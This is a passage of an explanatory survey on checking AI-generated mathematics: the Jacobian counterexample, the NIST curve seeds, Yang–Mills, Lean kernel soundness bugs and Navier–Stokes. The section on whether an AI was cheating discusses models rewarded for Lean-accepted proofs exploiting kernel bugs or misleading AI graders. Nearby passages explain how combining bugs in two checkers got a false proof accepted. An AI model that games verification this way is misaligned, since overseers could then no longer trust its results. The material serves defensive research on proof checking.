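To check it, a reader has to confirm that different inputs give the same outputs and that the determinant is constant. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the outputs are

- −(1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
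- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

No formula can recover the inputs from (−1/4, 0, 0), because it would have to return three different answers.

The determinant takes more work, since it involves nine rates of change. When x = 0, the last output changes only with x, at rate 2, so the determinant is 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2 for every y and z. It is also −2 for other values of x, because all the terms containing x, y or z cancel. The blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes short Mathematica code that does the whole calculation. Ramos and colleagues verified the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant developed separately from Lean, and other people posted a Lean check on the day of the announcement.

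When a result comes with a certificate, how often the model has been wrong doesn't affect whether the result can be trusted. In the precision formula given earlier, the number of wrong outputs matters only because a checker passes some of them, and this calculation passes practically none. The map that worked would still be a counterexample if Claude had first proposed a thousand that failed.

The model's own opinion doesn't matter either. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery of the counterexample, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found". Its training data presumably ended before the announcement. A reader could have found that Claude was wrong by doing the calculation.

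### Why the counterexample works

The calculation shows that the map is a counterexample, but not where it came from. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), points out how unlikely it looks. The determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree has 1,330 coefficients, and the 1,329 other than the constant term must all be zero. (Tao writes 1,299, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

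Tao's explanation starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Take the cubic

t(s − t/2)(s + t/2) = s²t − t³/4.

It has three linear factors. Any one of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, so three different pairs have the same product. These pairs correspond to the three points in the calculation above.

Doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic one also leaves the product unchanged, and so does any smaller rescaling. Tao rules this out by requiring the resultant, a quantity that is zero when the two polynomials share a root, to equal 1. Different pairs that are close together then never have the same product. A small change in the coefficients moves the roots only slightly, so it stays clear which root belongs to the linear factor, and the resultant fixes the scale. With this condition,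 multiplication loses information globally but not locally, as a counterexample requires.

Tao still had to turn this into a map on ordinary three-dimensional space. Each pair has five coefficients in total. The condition on the resultant removes one degree of freedom, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic removes another, so the remaining pairs form a three-dimensional space. This space is curved, but polynomial formulas happen to convert it exactly into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verified this with algebra but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

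Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton would expect mathematicians to understand why a result is true before believing it. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people believe a theorem only after they have read, criticized, generalized and absorbed it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) defends that view against machine-written proofs. The Jacobian counterexample is a difficult case for their view because people checked it on the first day and Tao was calling it a theorem on the second, before most mathematicians had any idea why it worked. Their argument is stronger for results that nobody can confirm with a short calculation.

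Many results are of that kind. A certificate can prove that something exists, such as a map that is an exception to a rule, but it usually can't prove that a rule has no exceptions. If the conjecture had been true in three dimensions, no single map could have proved it. The two-dimensional case remains open.

### The seeds behind US elliptic curves

Recomputation can also settle a historical question. In 2000 NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm who sent a message. Each curve came with a 20-byte string called a seed. A standard hash function scrambles the seed, and the result determines one of the numbers in the curve's equation.

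Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected that the agency had tried huge numbers of them until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The best available story came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

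In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a different origin for the seeds. They came from `drand48`, a standard random number generator, started from the time on the computer's clock. At each step it multiplies its current number by 25,214,903,917, adds 11 and keeps the last 48 binary digits. Anyone who starts it from the same second therefore gets the same sequence.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. He rewrote the procedure in another programming language to test the claim, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026). The program takes 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed and rejects any that don't give a valid curve. It reproduced the seeds of all five curves that NIST defined over prime fields, the type in common use.

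| Curve | Starting time (UTC) | Position of the published seed |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

The search found five seeds, and coincidence is not a realistic explanation. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying the first 10,000 candidates from each second gives about 6 × 10¹¹ strings in total. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-byte strings, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The chance that the search would find a given seed by luck is therefore less than one in 10³⁶.

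However, the reconstructed procedure accepts about twice as many seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions. For P-256, it accepts the 876th candidate, which is not in the standard, before reaching the 1,842nd.

Whether this rules out a backdoor depends on how much choice the NSA had. Valsorda calculates that even if the agency could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. The best-known theory of how it might have planted a weakness requires 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options.

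A billion options would still be enough to find a weakness that affected one curve in a million. But the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes consider it implausible that such a common weakness would have gone unnoticed through 25 years of public research. Confidence in the curves depends both on the calculation, which proves where the seeds came from, and on this less certain argument.

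### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair includes two points.

In 1946 Erdős noticed that a finer grid can have more unit distances. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart when the step between them is five spacings long. Such steps include 5 across and, because 3² + 4² = 5², 3 across and 4 up. There are 12 of them, counting every direction, and each distance joins two points, so the grid has nearly 6n unit distances. Other spacings allow more steps but need larger grids.

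The number of neighbours per point in Erdős's best grids grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, meaning that for any positive ε, the number of unit distances stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by finding arrangements with at least n¹⁺ᵟ unit distances for some fixed positive δ and arbitrarily large n. The main idea builds on a link between the grid and factoring. Mathematicians can write a grid point as a + bi, where i² = −1, and in this number system some primes split in two:

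5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Taking one factor from each line gives a step of length √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of steps. But the primes keep getting bigger, so each doubling requires enlarging the grid by a larger factor than the last, and the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

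The new construction replaces this number system with much larger ones, in which a single prime can split into many pairs of factors. A number in such a system has several complex coordinates. The construction uses steps that have length 1 in every coordinate, then keeps only one coordinate of each number and treats it as a point in the plane.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a number system with d coordinates offers 2ᵈ steps and needs 1,000ᵈ points. If n is the number of points, the number of steps is about the tenth root of n, because 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000. This power of n stays the same however large d becomes. In most families of number systems, the number of points needed grows much faster with d than in this example. The proof avoids this problem by using special families that number theorists have known about since the 1960s.

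This disproof has no short certificate. The conjecture is about what happens once n is large enough, so no single drawing or list of points can refute it. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, showed that the exponent can be 1.014. By a rough estimate, n would need about 10²¹ digits before that bound exceeded what Erdős's grids achieve, so a computer couldn't store the points' coordinates.

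Someone therefore had to read the argument, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified it. They also wrote a companion paper explaining the proof and its background, which required understanding the argument well enough to reconstruct it. That is a more demanding test than finding no error on a first reading. They could also look up the theorems about number systems that the proof cites, which would have exposed several of the false proofs in First Proof.

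Nine readers are far more than a typical paper gets, and they are unlikely to have all missed an error. But nine people working together are weaker evidence than nine independent referees, and no one has measured how often panels like this accept a false result. DeMillo and Lipton's account fits this case well, since outsiders had good reason to believe the result only after experts had absorbed it.

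### Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954, describes forces and the particles that carry them. It is best known for describing the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Unlike particles of light, the carriers of the strong force act on one another, which makes the theory much harder to work with. Physicists have calculated with it successfully for decades, but no one has proved that the quantum version is a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time).

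That proof is half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The other half is to show that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed positive amount of energy. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a formal proof of existence for the pure theory, which contains force carriers but no matter. The mass gap was still unproven in late November.

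OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts before publishing it. The chair, David Gross, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the prize problem. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked such "shepherds" to verify the proofs, explain them readably, check what earlier work they used and decide how to release them.

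Lean had already checked the logic of the proof. In a statement on 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean version with the informal one.

These questions are hard because an existence theorem proves only that some object has certain properties. If the list of properties is too short, a much simpler object than the intended one may have them all. For example, a theory of particles that never interact satisfies the usual general axioms for a quantum field theory, and mathematicians constructed such a theory long ago. A formal theorem stating only that some quantum field theory exists in four dimensions would therefore be true and easy to prove, but irrelevant to the prize.

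A separate project, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, shows how this can go wrong. Its documentation lists faults in its own formal statement of the Yang–Mills problem. In the real theory, a fixed formula determines the field strength from a more basic quantity, the connection, but the Lean statement stores the two independently. It also leaves out the algebraic operation, called a bracket, that makes force carriers act on one another. As a result, a two-dimensional toy model satisfies the existence part. Lean would correctly accept a proof based on that model, but the proof would not establish anything about the strong force.

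OpenAI's theorem had a similar but milder problem. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem offered as the test of the claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The existence result therefore stands, but the theorem OpenAI had put forward when it announced the result did not quite match its claim. The committee's tests depend on a human judgement about what counts as Yang–Mills theory. Other physicists can now examine that judgement in the Lean files the committee has published.

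The committee also found that OpenAI's material does not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. As with the Erdős problems, it took people who know the literature to notice this, because Lean cannot check who first had an idea. The omission does not affect whether the theorem is true, but it does affect how much credit the model deserves.

### Checking in private

While the committee worked, nobody else could examine the proof. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes pressure from mathematicians to publish it. In early November the committee hoped to release the Lean version within about a week, but the 1,147-page written proof would have to wait.

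The committee had a reasonable case for the delay, because if it had released everything at once, readers would have seen a valid Lean proof with no warning that the theorem was slightly too weak. But secrecy limits the checking to a few people. For weeks, outsiders had to rely on five people's judgment about Yang–Mills theory, whereas anyone could test the Jacobian counterexample within hours.

Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay before releasing material of this kind, but concluded that a group should not set such a policy for itself. The committee will release what it receives without waiting until physicists have discussed the matter openly. On 25 November it published all the remaining OpenAI material, marking each item as unassessed and noting the problems it already knew about.

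By then the committee had reported only on the first submission, about the pure theory. It had not yet given a verdict on OpenAI's claimed existence proofs for the full theory of the strong force, which includes matter, and for a unified theory that would describe the known particles at extremely small scales.

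## The false Collatz disproof that Lean accepted

The physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof relied on Lean to check its logic. Lean is very reliable at this, but in July 2026 its kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement.

The Collatz conjecture is about a simple procedure. Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then do the same to the result. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually leads to 1. It is almost a century old, and extensive testing has not found a single exception, as Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?*

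Some disproofs would be easy to check. If a number led back to itself without ever reaching 1, a computer could confirm this by following the loop. But if a number kept growing forever, no finite calculation could show it, and people would need a proof.

### Two checkers with different bugs

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and according to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), Lean reported that it depended on no axioms. It therefore passed the usual first checks on a Lean proof.

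On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in the kernel and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, as de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. They released a corrected version the same day, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

Gopinathan had reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof in Lean. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same bug could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture just as easily. Brossard used it to prove that 0 = 1.

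The bug involved types. Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof of it as an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type of natural numbers. The kernel checks a proof by confirming that an expression has the type it should have. If it accepts one badly typed expression, someone may be able to use it to build a proof of `False`.

Many Lean types are inductive, meaning their definitions list the ways to build their objects. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the new type inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a root and a list of smaller trees. For the nested part, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, which in the tree example stands in for "list of trees".

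"List" has a parameter, the type of its entries. Lists contain entries of this type, so the parameter also appears in the auxiliary type. But a type can also declare a phantom parameter, which it never uses in building its objects. A phantom parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so whatever someone had put in that position was not type-checked.

Lean's front end, which processes the code that users write, would have caught the badly typed expression. Kumar's code bypassed the front end by using metaprogramming (writing a program that constructs Lean definitions) to send a definition directly to the kernel. De Moura calls the fault a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

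Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, checked the expression that Lean's kernel missed. But the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. That copy did not verify the type name in a projection, an expression that takes one component out of a structure, such as the first entry of a pair. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix for it a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar's proof placed an expression that the old nanoda would accept where Lean's kernel did not check.

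| Checker | Did it check the hidden expression? | Did it check the type name in a projection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before the fix | No | Not in this position | Accepted the disproof |
| Week-old nanoda | Yes | No | Accepted the disproof |
| Up-to-date nanoda | Yes | Yes | Would reject it |

A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped. Its code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's code, so it had the same bug. Two checkers give independent evidence only for the parts their authors worked out separately.

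Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like these. Either way, a second checker protects less well against cheating than against honest mistakes. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger a bug in both programs, but someone trying to cheat can look for a bug in each and combine them.

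### Was an AI trying to cheat?

Kumar seems to have meant the disproof as a stunt. A post on the forum LessWrong, *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, describes it as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses Candle, a rival proof checker that Kumar helped write. According to the post, Claude and anyone who reviewed the disproof could see that it was cheating.

Breitner has not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. It is still reasonable to worry that one might, because a model rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts could be rewarded for exploiting a soundness bug, just as a prover can be rewarded for misleading an AI grader, though getting a false proof past Lean's kernel is much harder.

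Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, bet $256 on whether this will become a practical problem. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes the recommended checks but turns out to be flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined the proof, and the flaw must have taken at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

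Max expects training to produce models that cheat and thinks some of their tricks will get past a quick expert review. Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematical library, also expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks experts will notice. A proof that exploits a bug tends to look strange when someone inspects it in another way. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

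Thomas's argument is convincing for small proofs but weaker for proofs with millions of lines, where a suspicious definition is much easier to hide. Thomas admits to worrying about proofs that long.

### The bug hunt

Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug earlier that month, on 22 July. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that someone could exploit this bug to cheat only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat already existed.

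Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. It exports the proof from the sandbox where the untrusted code runs, compares the statement with a trusted copy and checks the proof in a separate process. This protects against Hulin's bug but not the Collatz bug, because the badly typed expression remained in the exported proof.

After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August they had found and fixed several more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them, and a cheat could exploit them only through metaprogramming.

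De Moura lists six fixes from this search. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three fixed definite soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and two fixed faults not known to let false proofs through. One of the definite bugs let a malicious program cause a clash by giving its own definitions the same names that the kernel generates for its auxiliary types. Only one of the six faults could get a false proof past comparator, and only if the user had not also run a checker such as nanoda.

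In July, de Moura predicted in a comment that Brossard quotes, "This is going to keep happening." De Moura published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt itself, on 24 August. In October, de Moura (2026) wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are "very effective at finding vulnerabilities" in software, including Lean's kernel.

The Collatz bug had probably been in Lean for years before anyone noticed it, since Brossard says it affected every earlier version of Lean 4. Breitner says that people had found very few serious kernel bugs before AI models became good at searching for them. The number of bugs found in 2026 therefore does not mean that Lean had become less reliable, and each fix makes it safer.

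An honest mistake in a proof is also very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs. Every bug found in the OpenAI search, like the Collatz bug, requires metaprogramming that sends the kernel something Lean would not normally produce. The bugs matter most when the prover has a reason to cheat and can write its own metaprograms.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. It relied on a bug in how Lean handles text strings, as Ilunga (2026) explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The company had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

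Lean has two versions of the function that cuts a piece out of a string. One is a logical definition, which Lean uses in proofs, and the other is fast compiled code. For a one-byte piece starting at an enormous position, far past the end of the string, the logical definition returned an empty string but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used the first result to prove that the piece was empty and the second to prove that it was not. Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation both follow from that contradiction.

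The kernel never runs the compiled code, so the proof had to use a command called `native_decide`, which runs the code and adds the answer as an axiom. That axiom was false, but the kernel correctly derived what follows from it, so this was not a kernel bug. `#print axioms` shows the extra axiom alongside Lean's standard three, so a careful reader would know that the proof also depends on Lean's compiler.

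The same command had shown nothing suspicious about the Collatz disproof, because it can reveal unwarranted assumptions in a proof but can't detect errors in how the kernel applies its rules.

Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the string bug about three hours after the report. Removing the remaining mismatch between the two versions took five days.

### The dispute over large kernels

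Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the Collatz disproof shows that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's kernel contains only a small amount of basic logic, and Isabelle's developers derive inductive types and recursive functions from that logic outside the kernel. This is much more work, but if they make a mistake, the derivation fails and cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, where a mistake can let a false proof through.

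Borrowing from Bertrand Russell, Paulson compares postulating what one wants to "theft" and deriving it to "honest toil". He recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle for people whose main concern is soundness. HOL Light and HOL4 have even better records than Isabelle, and Candle is a verified version of HOL Light.

Lean's history gives this argument some support. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper about the checker of that name, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. Lean 4's kernel has more features, including nested inductive types. The 2024 version of *Lean4Lean* warns that because of these changes, a 2019 proof that Lean is sound no longer directly applies. But nobody searched Lean 3 for bugs with the AI models of 2026, so its clean record may be partly due to less thorough searching.

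Breitner agrees that the code for nested types is complicated enough that mistakes are easy to make, but thinks doubts about the theory are exaggerated. In August Breitner released a tool that can construct any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones, with proofs that the constructed types follow the expected rules. This is very close to the honest toil that Paulson recommends.

Paulson also objects to how Lean stores proofs. Lean keeps a complete record of each proof, called a proof object, so that another program can check it later. Isabelle doesn't need this record because it uses a design by the computer scientist Robin Milner in which the programming language itself prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. The kernel applies each rule as the proof runs and can then discard the steps.

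Proof objects use a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed. He compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down.

De Moura drew the opposite conclusion in a postmortem published two days later. The disproof needed a different bug in each checker, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected it. OpenAI's search then found several faults, and nanoda caught all of them, which is the kind of case Paulson had not seen. These cases came from a deliberate search, not from a false proof that someone was trying to publish, but they show that a second checker often works when the first fails.

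De Moura also argues that proof objects let the kernel run in its own process, away from the code that built the proof. Some people had suggested restricting metaprogramming to prevent attacks like Kumar's. De Moura rejected this because a cheat could still write a bad proof file directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions whatever program they come from.

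The two sides partly disagree about whom a proof assistant should guard against. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, imagined a contractor who hides gaps in the verification of an operating system, perhaps by changing how formulas appear on the screen. Paulson thought that designing a proof assistant to resist such attacks "smacks of paranoia". That view was reasonable when people wrote nearly all formal proofs and had little to gain by attacking the kernel, but it is harder to defend now that untrusted AI models write millions of lines of Lean.

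Paulson is probably right that a smaller kernel would have fewer bugs, and de Moura is right that a second checker catches many of those that remain. Lean's developers have since worked on both approaches.

### The October repairs

In October Lean gained a command called `lake check`. It exports a finished project and has the official kernel recheck it in a separate program, without the rest of Lean. It does all of this inside a sandbox, which limits what untrusted code can do to the computer.

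Lean now also comes with four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four, along with a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where an ordinary build might give a wrong answer. The online version of comparator now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track nanoda's fixes daily, so a week-old copy should no longer be a problem there.

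Con-leche is the most important addition because it comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Breitner had first tried to build a checker that used set theory to justify every step of every proof it checked, but this required too much extra work to be practical. Con-leche instead relies on a single proof that covers everything it will accept.

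The proof interprets Lean in set theory. Each type stands for a set, and each object of that type stands for a member of the set. `False` has no proofs, so it stands for the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would have to stand for a member of the empty set, which is impossible. The argument covers every input, including nested types with phantom parameters and definitions built by a malicious metaprogram.

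Con-leche also executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. In November, people ran it on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Very large projects are still hard to recheck. When Kevin Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena. De Moura knows of one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries with over a billion. He says that external kernels, as currently run, cannot handle projects of that size.

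### What the consistency proof assumes

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, which an AI model wrote. This is slightly circular, since con-leche is supposed to protect users against bugs in that kernel. But a false proof could pass only by exploiting a bug still in the official kernel after the bug hunt. Anyone worried about this can also check the proof with nanoda, which shares neither the official kernel's code nor its programming language.

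The proof also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Con-leche's proof follows Mario Carneiro's earlier interpretation of Lean, which uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus axioms that provide inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets.

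Bresolin and Mamino (2026) explain in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that earlier work had shown Lean's logic to be consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. Relying on Lean therefore means assuming that this set theory is consistent, and its additional axioms make that a stronger assumption than the consistency of ZFC alone. If someone found a contradiction in the set theory, Lean's logic would contain one too.

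Bresolin and Mamino prove a closer match for statements about whole numbers and sets of them. Lean's logic can prove such a statement exactly when the set theory can. The Collatz conjecture is one of these statements, so a genuine Lean proof of it would mean that a proof also exists in set theory with the additional axioms.

A correct algorithm can still give wrong answers if the compiler translates it badly or the software that runs it has a bug. Con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and on Lean's code for handling very large numbers. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's compiler are unlikely to have the same bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is very well protected against this kind of error.

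Lean4lean may become the next verified kernel. In August its consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura says work on that part would have uncovered the Collatz bug. In October he expected the verification to be finished within a few months.

Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement it is given. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the even number, this version required their sum minus the even number to be zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and 3 + 3 counts as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the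 right total only for 6. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement was true, but it was not Goldbach's conjecture.

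## The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean translation

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The company published a written proof of more than 160 pages and a separate proof in Lean. In October three mathematicians showed that the two proofs use different arguments in places. Lean's check establishes the theorem, but because of these differences it doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

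### With and without an external force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as a continuous substance and not as separate molecules. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f and ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, and the left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side is the sum of the effects of pressure p, viscosity (which has strength ν and smooths out differences in velocity) and any external force f, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed.

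The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers the prize for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Claim | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | Smooth flows always stay smooth | None |
| B | Periodic (repeating in every direction) | Smooth flows always stay smooth | None |
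| C | Infinite | Some smooth flow breaks down | Allowed |
| D | Periodic | Some smooth flow breaks down | Allowed |

OpenAI proved C and D. Its written proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, starts with a fluid at rest. For any positive viscosity, the paper constructs a smooth force that acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time. This force sets the fluid moving so that its speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

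Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations for some force, because one can work out all the other terms and call whatever is left over f. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up but leaves a smooth force. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks. If τ is the time remaining before the blow-up, the vortex's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. Its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). The kinetic energy of the core is roughly its volume times the square of its speed:

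τ × τ^(1/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

This goes to zero even though the speed becomes infinite. Joining the vortex to the calmer fluid outside leaves a force that is not smooth in the ring between them. The proof adds rapidly oscillating pulses to cancel the worst of this force, then removes the remaining errors through repeated corrections.

Most experts had hoped to settle the question without an external force. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the mathematician Luis Silvestre says that the Clay problem is settled but the most important problem is still open. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. OpenAI did prove blow-up without a force for the Euler equations, but those equations leave out viscosity.

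### The written proof and the Lean code

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. They found the proof about 88 hours after the project's first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a different model, then spent 17 hours producing and checking the Lean version.

OpenAI's online code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes its contents as formalizations of "the results presented in" the written papers. For Navier–Stokes, these results are statements C and D for every positive viscosity. The repository also explains how to check the code with comparator, the tool described in the previous section. As Rute (2025) explained in a discussion among Lean users, comparator needs a "challenge file" that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. This lets people examine the statement without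 reading the proof.

Some news reports did not distinguish the theorem from the written proof. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That claim is fair for the Lean proof, and so for the theorem, but not for the paper that mathematicians would read.

### Finding a proof or translating one

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks, both called autoformalization. One is to find a formal proof of a statement, using a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate a text faithfully, so that each definition, lemma and step means the same in Lean as in the original.

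Lean checks whether a proof is valid, so an AI model can keep revising its code until Lean accepts it. The model does not have to follow the written argument as it does this. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the factorization

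p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and the claim that both factors are nonnegative for these values of x. Both parts are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorization is

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1),

which proves the result immediately, since a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative here either.

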